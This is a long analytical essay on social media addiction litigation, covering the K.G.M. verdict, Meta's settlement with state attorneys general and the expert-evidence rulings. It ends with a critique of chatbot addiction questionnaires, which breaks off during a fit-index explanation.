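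Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist who treats adults and children, concluded that social media overuse and addiction cause or worsen depression, anxiety and eating disorders in young people. She described the addiction using Griffiths's six components. The companies objected that the DSM does not list the condition and that no authority had "codified" the questionnaires she relied on. Kuhl answered that a condition's absence from the DSM "does not, without more" justify excluding an expert who believes it exists. She also found no authority that bars experts from using a scale already common in research and practice.

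Kuhl supported the point about the DSM by citing the passage in *Garner* about the cancer agency. The two situations differ somewhat, because the agency had not yet concluded that diesel exhaust causes lymphoma, whereas the DSM's reviewers had considered general internet use as an addiction and declined to include it. But they made that decision for a manual published in 2013, before much of the research on social media existed. A judge who treated the manual as a complete list of real conditions would also have had to exclude an expert on tobacco dependence in 1979, a year before the manual recognised it. Kuhl's conclusion therefore seems right, even if *Garner* does not fully support it.

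The companies also complained that Bagot's vocabulary in court did not match her clinical work. She replied that she regarded social media "addiction", "overuse", "problematic use" and "compulsive use" as equivalent disorders, and Kuhl thought the companies were arguing over words. Their objection was stronger than Kuhl allowed. Overuse can mean nothing more than long hours, and the survey of *Asheron's Call* players found that high engagement and addiction look different. An expert who combines studies of long hours with studies of compulsion may be mixing two groups, only one of which is ill. Under *Sargon*, however, a flaw like this is usually a matter for cross-examination.

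Anna Lembke, who heads an addiction medicine clinic at Stanford, made the stronger claim that recognised authorities had accepted and validated social media addiction as a psychiatric condition, while conceding that neither manual lists it. Her main evidence that doctors can diagnose it was the Social Media Disorder Scale, a questionnaire that Regina van den Eijnden, Jeroen Lemmens and Patti Valkenburg published in 2016. Its nine questions come from the DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder. Lembke called the scale valid because the WHO and researchers in peer-reviewed studies had relied on it, though she does not use it with her own patients.

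This is weak support for a diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association regarded the gaming criteria as provisional, and replacing "gaming" with "social media" does not change that. Other researchers' use of the scale shows that they find it convenient, and perhaps that it gives consistent results, but not that a high scorer is ill. Billieux and colleagues had criticised this procedure for turning everyday activities into addictions.

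In her clinical work, Lembke relies on what she calls the "4 Cs": loss of control, compulsion, craving, and continued use despite the consequences. She also counts tolerance and withdrawal, and she does not require every sign. The companies argued that by this definition people could be addicted to almost anything they enjoy, including Victorian novels, outtakes from *American Idol*, and videos of people popping pimples.

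Kuhl checked the transcript and found that the companies had misdescribed Lembke's testimony. Lembke had said only that an addiction to Victorian novels was possible. When asked about the pimple videos, she had said that people get addicted to a platform designed to be addictive and that the content matters less. A defence lawyer had asked her about someone who runs three miles every other day and becomes irritable at work after missing a run. Lembke would not diagnose an addiction, because she saw no sign of compulsion and would need to know how severe and pervasive the irritability was. Kuhl considered the 4 Cs a simplified version of the DSM-5 criteria for substance use disorders. She added that the companies had frequently misrepresented the evidence, which did not inspire confidence in them.

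The example of the runner helps Lembke, because a definition of addiction that fitted every pleasure would have included the runner. But a clinician's judgement about severity kept the runner from being diagnosed. The studies that Lembke and the other experts cited mostly relied on questionnaires, and a questionnaire's total score doesn't include that judgement.

The companies also pointed out that Lembke had no study measuring how much dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward, people release when using social media. She had reasoned by analogy with other addictions. She also said that doctors have no brain scan or blood test for any addiction and diagnose it from patterns of behaviour. Kuhl accepted this. Tobacco dependence had entered the DSM on the same kind of evidence.

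### "Problematic use" and the evidence of harm

Drew Cingel, who studies children and media at the University of California, Davis, is not a clinician. The companies argued that he had not defined "excessive use", "problematic use" or "addiction", and they emphasized his testimony that even two minutes of social media a day might do harm if it interfered with sleep. Kuhl saw nothing improper in that, and she pointed out that elsewhere in his report he had defined problematic use as use that displaces sleep, that the person feels unable to stop, and that damages relationships with parents or friends.

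She also observed that the companies' own internal documents refer to "problematic use". A company that studies problematic use among its customers can't easily tell a court that the phrase has no meaning, although the documents don't show that the companies' staff and Cingel meant the same thing by it.

Kuhl did limit Cingel's testimony. Because he is not a psychologist, he could not tell jurors how to define a medical diagnosis or say whether the harm amounted to a disorder, but he could testify that social media use can harm mental health more generally. She relied on an earlier case about emotional distress, for which California has no fixed standard of evidence.

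The companies also objected that Gary Goldfield, another of the plaintiffs' experts, had applied the Bradford Hill criteria to many kinds of mental harm at once. Epidemiologists use these nine considerations, which include strength, consistency and timing, to judge whether an association is causal. In lawsuits over acetaminophen (paracetamol) taken during pregnancy, a federal judge had criticised experts for grouping autism with attention-deficit disorder and other conditions in this way. Kuhl distinguished those lawsuits because their plaintiffs sought compensation for two specific disorders, whereas the plaintiffs before her alleged a wide range of mental and emotional harm. Her reasoning is sensible as far as it goes, but it oddly lets an expert be less specific when the plaintiff alleges a less specific injury.

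Much of the underlying research consists of surveys that record young people's social media use and their mood at the same time. Dimitri Christakis, a paediatrician, cited a survey of American high-school students in which frequent use was associated with a 35 per cent higher risk of persistent sadness and a 21 per cent higher risk of seriously considering suicide. He acknowledged that sadness might lead to social media use instead of the reverse, and thought it more likely that each worsens the other. Cingel cited a study of Icelandic teenagers, which said it was unknown whether the link was causal and that the effects might be too small to matter clinically.

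The companies also cited a 2024 report from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Kuhl left this for cross-examination too. The report seriously weakens any claim of a scientific consensus, which both Bagot and Christakis made. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that social media can seriously harm some teenagers, because an average over millions can hide harm to a small group.

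### Separating the design from the content

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects platforms from claims that treat them as the publisher of what their users post. Kuhl had earlier ruled that plaintiffs could recover for harm from design features, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, but not from other people's posts. The companies argued that no expert could tell the two kinds of harm apart.

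They had some evidence for this. A lawyer asked Bagot whether she knew of any study in which two groups saw the same posts but used different features. She could not name one offhand, and explained that content and features are intertwined. Kuhl still thought the existing research tended to suggest that features common to all the platforms were responsible, because many of the studies had found a link with poor mental health regardless of what the participants were viewing.

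That inference is weak, because a survey that doesn't record what teenagers watched doesn't rule out content as the cause. If a third of them saw posts that made them miserable, the survey could still show that heavier users were unhappier on average. A better test would show two groups the same posts, one with autoplay and endless scrolling and the other without, and the companies are best placed to run it.

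Kuhl's legal reasons are stronger. An expert on general causation has to show only that the design can cause harm, and can accept that content also does. The companies' argument would also protect almost any feature, since no feature has much effect without content. The companies themselves had said that a blank screen would not keep anyone from sleeping. Kuhl left jurors to separate the effects of design from those of content. She compared this to the familiar task of deciding how much of a woman's depression her employer caused by wrongfully dismissing her, when she was also going through a divorce.

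### The K.G.M. trial

The first plaintiff to reach a jury was a young woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. The companies asked Kuhl to reject her claims without a trial. At a hearing in October 2025, a defence lawyer argued that only an expert can identify the medical cause of a physical injury. Kuhl asked how the law could distinguish a distressed person who sees a doctor from one who does not, according to Bloomberg Government. If Kuhl had decided that people can testify to the cause of their own distress, plaintiffs might have needed much less expert testimony on addiction.

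Kuhl refused the companies' request in November, in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025). She relied partly on Bagot and partly on K.G.M.'s own testimony that YouTube, particularly its autoplay feature, had contributed to her "social media addiction", and that social media had contributed to her anxiety and depression. Calling oneself addicted does not prove a disorder, as the letters to Ivan Goldberg about his mock diagnosis suggest. But K.G.M. was a good witness to how she had used the apps and how she had felt, and Kuhl needed only enough evidence to let a jury decide the cause.

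Snap settled with K.G.M. on 20 January 2026. TikTok reached an agreement a week later, hours before jury selection began, as Bloomberg Government reported in *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). Meta and YouTube went to trial.

K.G.M.'s lawyer, Mark Lanier, told jurors that the companies had engineered addiction in children's brains. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he did not believe people could be clinically addicted to social media, and distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use". A few months earlier, the companies had asked Kuhl to exclude Cingel, arguing in part that "problematic use" was undefined.

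A juror could have believed that K.G.M. was addicted and still have accepted the companies' defence, which did not rest on the definition of addiction. A lawyer's analysis from Thomson Reuters (2026) describes causation as the central issue of the trial, meaning whether the platforms' design had injured K.G.M. or her own life and background had. According to LexBlog, the companies also argued that she kept using the apps for their content, not the "scroll mechanism", and that no warning would have changed her behaviour.

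Jurors answered seven questions about each company. The first two on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) concerned negligence:

1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The other five questions concerned warnings. Jurors had to decide whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise it. They then decided whether Meta had failed to warn adequately, whether a reasonable company would have given a warning, and whether the failure was a substantial factor in causing K.G.M. harm. The court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) repeated the questions for YouTube. None of the fourteen questions mentioned addiction, a diagnosis or a disorder.

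On 25 March 2026 the jury answered yes to all of these questions. It set K.G.M.'s compensation at $3 million and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. On a *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, jurors also found clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". That finding allowed another $3 million in punitive damages, as the plaintiff's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center explain in *Court Upholds Historic $6M Verdict Against Meta and Google*.

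### Whether the jury had to find a disorder

The jury had to find "harm", which the form did not define, and it could do so without finding that social media addiction exists. In her September ruling, Kuhl had described the companies as potentially liable if their design led plaintiffs to become "addicted to or otherwise engaged in social media use" that harmed them. The phrase "or otherwise engaged" made a finding of addiction unnecessary. A juror who thought K.G.M. had an illness comparable to alcoholism and one who thought she was an anxious girl whom Instagram had made more anxious could both answer yes.

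The "substantial factor" standard also made a precise diagnosis less important. As Thomson Reuters notes, a negligent company does not have to be the only cause of the harm. K.G.M. had to persuade jurors that the companies' negligence had contributed substantially to whatever harm she suffered. She did not have to show that the apps caused every symptom, or that addiction explained symptoms that depression could not.

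The verdict form may omit addiction simply because it draws on California's standard forms, which refer to "harm" so that courts can use them for many kinds of injury. Its question about a substantial factor follows the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence* (2025), and several of its questions about warnings closely resemble the council's *CACI No. VF-1205. Products Liability*. The jury also did not decide whether Instagram was a defective product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the court had ruled that social media platforms are not products, so jurors judged how the companies had behaved.

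The argument over addiction still mattered to the result. Compulsion was K.G.M.'s main explanation of how a design could hurt her regardless of what she watched, and she needed witnesses who could explain it. If Kuhl had treated the DSM as a complete list of conditions, Bagot and Lembke could not have told jurors about social media addiction, and the companies would have had a much stronger case for ending the lawsuit before trial. The verdict does not show what jurors made of that evidence.

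K.G.M. alleged that she was addicted to social media, but the jury made no finding that Instagram or YouTube is addictive, although news reports often call the outcome a social media addiction verdict. Other plaintiffs therefore can't rely on such a finding in their own cases, as Florida smokers could with the *Engle* jury's finding that nicotine is addictive.

### After the verdict

On 9 June 2026 Kuhl denied the companies a new trial and again rejected their argument that Section 230 protects them, as Insurance Journal reported in *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). She also refused to set the verdict aside and found ample evidence for the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). American Bazaar (2026) quotes her as finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design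 had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform". She noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. But those instructions can't show that jurors separated the effects of design from those of content, which the plaintiffs' own experts called intertwined.

A Meta spokesperson said that K.G.M.'s legal theory was an improper attempt to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment. The company appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). If the higher court decides the appeal on those two laws, it could uphold or overturn the verdict without considering whether social media addiction is real.

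In April, Kuhl also refused to bar later juries from hearing evidence of other possible causes of plaintiffs' problems, such as sexual assault, as the Daily Journal reported in *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). The companies have a fair claim to this evidence, because a teenager's depression can have many causes and no test can show which one is responsible. The ruling also means that a plaintiff may have to listen to lawyers discuss the worst events of her life in open court.

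No later case in the Los Angeles group had produced a verdict by early November. The next plaintiff due for trial, a girl from Florida known as R.K.C., reached agreements with YouTube, TikTok and Snap. She then dropped her claim against Meta days before the trial, according to *Meta Dodges Second Teen Harm Trial as Plaintiff Drops Case* (Mitchell, 2026). Mitchell found no public explanation for her decision.

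Jury selection began in October in a trial of two more plaintiffs' claims. They alleged that features such as endless scrolling had kept them hooked and harmed their mental health, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*. *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) identifies them as K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, and S.J., aged 16. Meta settled with K.D.B. on 30 October. Snap settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November, ending the trial before the court had finished choosing a jury, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

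## The states' case against Meta: can a denial of addiction be false?

The attorneys general of 29 states sued Meta over its public statements, in a federal lawsuit that began in October 2023. According to the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), which both sides signed, the states alleged that Meta had repeatedly misled people about the dangers of Facebook and Instagram to young users. K.G.M. had to convince a jury that Meta had harmed her, but for this claim the states needed false or misleading statements rather than an injured plaintiff. Some of the statements they chose were denials that the products are addictive, so whether those statements were true depended on whether social media addiction exists.

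The states also alleged that some design features were unfair to young users, and that Meta had broken the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) by collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The COPPA claim did not depend on addiction.

### The denials and Meta's argument

The states produced more than a hundred statements that they considered deceptive. Four that came up in the lawyers' arguments concerned addiction:

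- In 2018 Meta told the BBC that "at no stage does wanting something to be addictive factor into" its design process.
- In 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Congress, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive."
- Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, told Congress the same year, "I disagree with calling our products addictive."
- A senator then asked Davis whether Meta's business model was to keep more people looking for longer. She replied that this was not how Meta builds its products.

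Meta asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal social media lawsuits in Oakland, to rule for it without a trial. Its argument about addiction can be set out in four steps:

1. Social media addiction is not an accepted diagnosis, since neither the DSM-5 nor ICD-11 lists it.
2. A statement that a product is not addictive is false only if such a condition exists and the product causes it.
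3. Meta's denials therefore cannot be false.
4. Nobody can knowingly tell a falsehood about a condition that science has not established, so Meta's executives cannot have lied.

The first step is true, and the second is reasonable if "addictive" is a clinical term. The second step resembles the view of Borsboom and colleagues that an attribute must exist to be measured. But the third step follows from the first only if we also assume that a condition missing from the manuals does not exist. Doctors who support the diagnosis of gaming disorder think people had the condition before it entered the ICD. If a condition existed only once the manuals listed it, a company could truthfully deny causing any new psychological harm until psychiatrists added it to the manuals.

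The fourth step has a different weakness. Meta described the science as uncertain at best. Uncertainty makes it harder to prove that an executive knew Instagram was addictive, but it does not support a flat denial. An executive who does not know whether a product is addictive can say so. Mosseri came closer to doing so than Davis did, because he spoke about what the research suggested.

The argument also fits some of the four statements better than others. The denial to the BBC was about what Meta's designers wanted, so it would be false if they had wanted to make the product addictive, whether or not they succeeded. Davis's reply to the senator did not mention addiction, so evidence that Meta designed its products to increase the time people spend on them could contradict it without any psychiatric evidence.

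### The judge's answers

Gonzalez Rogers rejected Meta's argument on 29 June 2026 in the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Neither side had given her a full list of the disputed statements, but one that a jury might find deceptive was enough to send the deception claims to trial.

She held that the manuals do not settle the matter, partly because the DSM-5 appeared in 2013 and researchers have since studied social media for more than a decade. She added that the American Psychiatric Association has defined "social media addiction" in more recent statements, which suggested to her that a later manual may include it.

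The DSM's age is a weaker reason than it seems, because ICD-11 is newer and the association revised the DSM-5 in 2022. Gismondi and Waxman (2025), in *Courts Must Stick To The Science On Digital Addiction Claims*, point out that the revised text still describes social media use as "not considered analogous to Internet gaming disorder". This counts against questionnaires based on the gaming criteria, including the scale Anna Lembke relied on in Los Angeles, but it does not rule out an addiction to social media. The association's recent statements are better evidence for the judge's view, although an organisation can define a term without accepting it as a diagnosis.

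Her answer on the second step matters more. Meta's executives had denied in general terms that the products were addictive, without referring to any diagnosis. The states took the denials to mean that Facebook and Instagram are not designed in ways that cause teenagers to use them compulsively and to their detriment. Gonzalez Rogers thought this reading was reasonable. If the evidence showed that the platforms are designed that way, a jury could find the denials untrue as a reasonable person would understand them.

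On this reading, the states could win without proving that a disorder exists. They would still need evidence that teenagers use Instagram compulsively, that this harms them, and that the design is responsible, so the measurement problems would remain. The reading seems fair to Meta, because it used an everyday word in public and most parents who heard it would not have had a psychiatric diagnosis in mind. Meta's best reply is that Mosseri referred to "the research", which might lead a listener to expect the researchers' meaning. But the 2021 sentence that the states quoted does not include the distinction he drew at the K.G.M. trial between "clinical" addiction and "problematic use".

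Gonzalez Rogers also declined to separate "addictive", "compulsive", "problematic" and "excessive" use, because the experts, the scientific literature and Meta's own documents use the words interchangeably. One internal document says researchers define problematic use as a reported lack of control that people feel harms their lives, which is very close to what the states took "addictive" to mean. If the everyday meaning applies, a company that admits to problematic use among its users has conceded much of what it denies when it rejects the word "addiction".

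"Excessive" is harder to justify as a synonym because, like "overuse" in Kara Bagot's testimony, it can simply mean long hours. According to the order, millions of teenagers use Meta's platforms between midnight and four in the morning in a given week. Many of them are probably losing sleep, but the figure does not show how many cannot control their use.

The judge found a genuine dispute about the "existence, qualities, and/or scope" of social media addiction, and about whether Meta's denials were false, and left both questions for trial. At this stage a judge has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion. The California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026) celebrated the order with some reason, since a ruling for Meta would have ended the lawsuit, but the judge decided only that a jury could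 reasonably agree with the states.

Meta also raised defences that did not depend on the meaning of addiction. It argued that the states needed consumer surveys to show that the statements would mislead people, and cited a case about whether pet owners thought "biologically appropriate" food was free of the chemical BPA. Gonzalez Rogers replied that Meta's statements plainly suggest that its products are not addictive, so the states did not need a survey.

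Meta also claimed protection for its testimony to Congress under the doctrine that had kept some of the tobacco companies' testimony out of the judgment against them. The judge refused because the states had evidence that Meta deliberately spread its testimony to the public afterwards. A company can therefore lose the protection if it repeats its testimony in a publicity campaign.

### What Meta's executives knew

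Meta counts 13 states whose laws require some form of knowledge. It argued that even if some employees believed the products were addictive, the states could not attribute that belief to the executives who spoke publicly. The objection is reasonable, because in a company with tens of thousands of employees, some will hold almost any given view of its products.

Gonzalez Rogers answered it with documents that involved the speakers. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, received an email, copied to Mosseri and others, that gave statistics about problematic use and mentioned "increasing scientific evidence" that Facebook harmed well-being. Davis had written an email about issues "such as around addiction". When a lawyer asked Zuckerberg under oath whether Meta knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, he said yes. One employee had written that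 "IG is a drug" and that Mosseri "freaked out" when the employee brought up dopamine.

Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Davis used the word "addiction" herself, though she might have been describing other people's complaints. Zuckerberg admitted knowing about problematic use, but that means he knew about addiction only if the two terms mean the same thing. The message about dopamine shows that someone told Mosseri something he did not want to hear. He could have been reckless to ignore it, but if he rejected the claim, he did not know it was true. The judge needed only enough evidence for a jury to find that the executives knew, and together the documents probably meet that standard.

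Other internal documents are more relevant to whether the denials were false than to who knew they were. A 2019 presentation on teenagers' well-being described addiction as "common on IG" and most likely among older teenage girls. A 2023 presentation reported that 56 per cent of the teenagers surveyed found it difficult to manage their time on social media. Those who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram.

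These findings are weak evidence of a disorder. Meta's employees may use "addiction" as loosely as anyone else, and the 56 per cent must include many teenagers who only wish they spent less time on their phones. Deleting the app also suggests some control over it, although many people addicted to smoking quit too. But the loose wording helps the states if the question is what "addictive" means to ordinary people. Employees who had studied Instagram's users thought the everyday word fitted, while executives were telling the public that it did not. A similar contrast between private and public statements helped the government defeat the tobacco companies, though only after a full trial.

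### Experts under Rule 702

The states also relied on expert witnesses. In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence determines whether a jury may hear them, as *Sargon* does in California's courts. A 2023 amendment made explicit that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, which include reliable principles and methods. Judges also consider four factors from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*: whether others can test the expert's theory or technique, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it produces errors, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

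The missing DSM entry matters mainly for general acceptance, which is only one of the four factors. The states can easily show peer review, because journals have published many studies of social media addiction. The error rate is probably the hardest factor for them, because researchers can check a questionnaire's results only against a clinician's judgement. Questionnaires for depression have the same problem, although clinicians agree much more about what depression is.

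Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the plaintiffs' causation experts before she considered Meta's argument about falsity. She apparently issued that earlier ruling by late March 2026, based on the docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, she held for the first time that the manuals do not settle whether social media addiction exists. She also declined to exclude two experts whose opinions the states later used. Bradley Zicherman concluded that clinicians can measure and diagnose social media addiction by adapting the American Psychiatric Association's addiction criteria. Mitch Prinstein, a clinical psychologist, concluded that features of Meta's platforms encourage problematic use "consistent with clinical dependency" and interfere with important parts of teenagers' lives.

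Zicherman's claim is easier to challenge than Prinstein's because he proposes the procedure that Billieux and colleagues had criticised. Prinstein's opinion better fits the states' everyday reading of "addictive" because it concerns use that disrupts a teenager's life and does not require a new diagnosis.

Lawyers who represent companies have criticised the ruling. Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026) summarises an article in which three of the firm's lawyers argue that Gonzalez Rogers let the jury decide questions that the 2023 amendment assigns to judges. They discuss the companies' complaints that the experts relied on general research about social media, stretched its findings, neglected other explanations, and did not connect their opinions to particular design features. The firm has an interest in stricter screening of experts,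 and the article ends with advice for defence lawyers.

The objection about design features is the strongest, at least against the states' unfairness claims. Because Section 230 protects much of what platforms do, Gonzalez Rogers had limited those claims to filters that alter a person's appearance, tools for restricting time on the platform, and Instagram's multiple-accounts function. A survey linking general social media use to depression reveals little about any of these. The objection is weaker against the deception claims, because Meta's executives had denied that the products as a whole were addictive.

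More than a year before the ruling, Gismondi and Waxman, of the corporate law firm DLA Piper, argued that questionnaires such as the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale rely on self-reports, and that heavy internet users are more likely to answer them. They also thought that poor grades and trouble with parents might simply be part of adolescence.

The objection to self-reports would also apply to much of psychiatry, and a skewed sample mainly distorts estimates of how many people have a condition. The objection about adolescence is stronger because it concerns discriminant validity, which here means whether a measure of addiction captures something distinct from ordinary teenage behavior. An expert can answer it only by comparing heavy users with similar teenagers who use social media much less.

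Gismondi and Waxman acknowledged that judges disagree about testimony on conditions the DSM does not list. In *United States v. Ray* (2022), a New York court excluded an expert on "delusion-like beliefs", partly because these were a symptom and not a recognised disorder. But in *S.M. v. J.K.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Gonzalez Rogers, held that departing from the DSM's criteria does not automatically make a diagnosis unreliable. Gismondi and Waxman replied that the DSM recognises the condition in that case. They were right, so the case gives only partial support to a judge who admits testimony about an unlisted condition.

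Gonzalez Rogers excluded some of what each side offered. On 30 March 2026 she excluded three opinions by two of the companies' experts in a Kentucky school district's lawsuit, according to the Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). The companies could not present expert testimony in that case that social media isn't harmful for children.

### Two trials without a verdict

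The states' trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. It covered consumer-protection claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, and COPPA claims by all 29 states. The states' lawyer told jurors that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to young people's mental health, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*.

The two sides disagreed widely about what Meta should pay if it lost. Meta said the four states wanted up to $1.4 trillion in penalties, although the states put the figure nearer $200 billion, according to Reuters' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026). Meta's own estimate was $4 million. At a July hearing, Gonzalez Rogers called the $1.4 trillion "unreasonable" and the $4 million "not even a slap on the hand", according to Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids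 In Social Media MDL*.

Tennessee had sued Meta separately in its own courts, and a Nashville jury heard opening statements on 27 July, according to CVN's *State of Tennessee v. META Platforms Inc., et al*. Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti argued that Meta's employees had learned of the harm to teenagers from the company's research, but that the public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*.

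According to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*, a Meta safety executive told the Nashville jury that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but had seen no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use". Her answer was more cautious than the denials of 2021 and would have been much harder to attack as false. But if problematic use already means losing control in a way that harms one's life, she would have to explain what further evidence would distinguish it from addiction.

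Neither jury reached a verdict. On 26 August Meta settled with a coalition of 51 attorneys general, including Tennessee's, and denied wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers approved the federal agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The Oakland trial was in its second week, and the Nashville trial was near its end, as News From The States reported.

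Meta will pay up to $16.68 billion over the claims about young users and another $459.3 million to settle older privacy claims, for the total of $17.1 billion given in many news reports. About $5 billion of this depends on Google and TikTok adopting similar protections and paying about $5.3 billion each, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). Tennessee's share is $751.9 million, according to Baker Donelson's *17 Billion and Counting*.

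It is unclear how much the argument over addiction contributed to this result. The order of 29 June meant that Meta could not end the deception claims by pointing to the manuals. But the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, and Meta also faced the COPPA claims and potentially enormous penalties. In March, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million. Safety covers much more than addiction, so that verdict does not show how a jury would have judged Mosseri's and Davis's denials.

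The settlement changes Meta's products without requiring anyone to decide whether social media addiction exists. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. These limits apply whether or not a teenager can stop using Instagram. Meta must also hide the number of likes from users under 18 and accept an independent auditor. An injunction forbids misleading statements about its safety features, but the announced terms do not require notices like those in which tobacco companies had to call smoking highly addictive.

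## Chatbot addiction questionnaires and what they measure

Researchers have adapted most chatbot addiction questionnaires from older ones about social media, smartphones or gaming. A common source is the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which has six statements, one for each of Griffiths's components of addiction. One statement is about spending a lot of time thinking about social media or planning to use it. People rate how often each statement applies to them, from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"). The Bergen scale was itself adapted from a scale about Facebook, and according to *Development and Validation of the Social Network Addiction Scale (SNAddS-6S)*, the main change was replacing the word "Facebook".

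### How researchers make a scale

Researchers adapted the Bergen scale to chatbots in 2023, according to *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Others started from scales for smartphones, mobile apps or computers, and one study took seven items from a scale of fast-food addiction, according to the review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026). The changes can be very small. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, reused several existing scales. It dropped overlapping statements and standardised the answer options, but otherwise only added the word "chatbot" after "AI".

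Researchers then survey whoever is easy to reach, often university students. They run a factor analysis, which checks whether the answers go together in the expected pattern, and report Cronbach's alpha. If alpha is high, they usually call the scale reliable and often call it valid too.

Billieux and colleagues had criticised this method, and Dagnino and colleagues object that most chatbot scales are likewise based on an assumed but untested resemblance to older addictions. A questionnaire limited to Griffiths's six components can't detect features specific to chatbot use, such as preferring a chatbot's company to other people's.

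Chen and colleagues developed their scale more carefully than most. They interviewed 31 Chinese students about their chatbot use, wrote 51 statements, tried them on 547 students, kept 20, and tested those on another 687. But they chose the 31 because these students already rated themselves as highly dependent, so the interviews could not show how dependent users differ from contented heavy users. One of the scale's four parts measures whether the chatbot improves the user's mood, so a student whom it cheers up gets a higher dependence score even if nothing else is wrong.

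### A worked example

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 statements based on the DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), a psychiatrist's review of the field, reports that the scale was developed with 1,040 Taiwanese adults. *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (Tiring and İslamoğlu, 2026) translates the scale and includes enough numbers for a reader to check the study's conclusion.

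The translation was careful. Five people translated the statements into Turkish, another five translated them back, three experts reviewed the result, and 20 people explained how they understood it. The survey was weaker, because Tiring and İslamoğlu recruited through Instagram, WhatsApp, Telegram and university networks, and 73 per cent of their 301 respondents were between 18 and 28. All had confirmed that they were active ChatGPT users, yet 105 reported zero hours of use. Some may have rounded down, but only 15 reported four hours or more. The average answer to every statement was below 2, where 1 means strong disagreement. The sample therefore probably included few people with the problem that the scale is meant to detect.

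Alpha was excellent, at 0.91, but the factor analysis went less well. A factor is an unobserved attribute that might explain why answers go together, and a loading is the strength of the link between one statement and that factor. An exploratory analysis, which looks for factors without fixing the pattern in advance, found one factor that accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in answers. A confirmatory analysis then tests whether a stated model, here a single factor called problematic ChatGPT use, can reproduce the correlations in the data.

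In a one-factor model, the predicted correlation between the answers to two statements is the product of the statements' loadings. Statements 8 and 9 have loadings of 0.901 and 0.862, so the predicted correlation is 0.78, close to the actual 0.80. Statements 1 and 2 have loadings of 0.405 and 0.400, so the predicted correlation is 0.16, but the actual correlation is 0.53. These two statements must share something that the single factor leaves out.

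Fit indices summarise such mismatches across all the statements. The table uses the cut-offs that Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) applied to their own scale in *LLM-D12*.

| Index | What it measures | Usual cut-off | Turkish scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative Fit Index (CFI) | Improvement over a model in which no answers are related | At least 0.90 acceptable, 0.95 good | 0.819 |
| Tucker-Lewis Index (TLI) | The same improvement, with a penalty for complexity | At least 0.90 acceptable, 0.95 good | 0.774 |
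| Root Mean Square Error of Approximation (RMSEA) | Misfit relative to the model's complexity and the sample size | At most 0.08 adequate, below 0.06 close | 0.178 |
| Standardised Root Mean Square Residual (SRMR) | Typical gap between actual and predicted correlations | At most 0.08 | 0.107 |

CFI and RMSEA both start from chi-square (χ²), a measure of total mismatch between a model and the data. Eleven statements have 55 correlations between them. A one-factor model explains these with 11 loadings, which leaves 44 "degrees of freedom" (df). With *M* for the model, *B* for the baseline in which no answers are related, and *N* for the number of people, the formulas are

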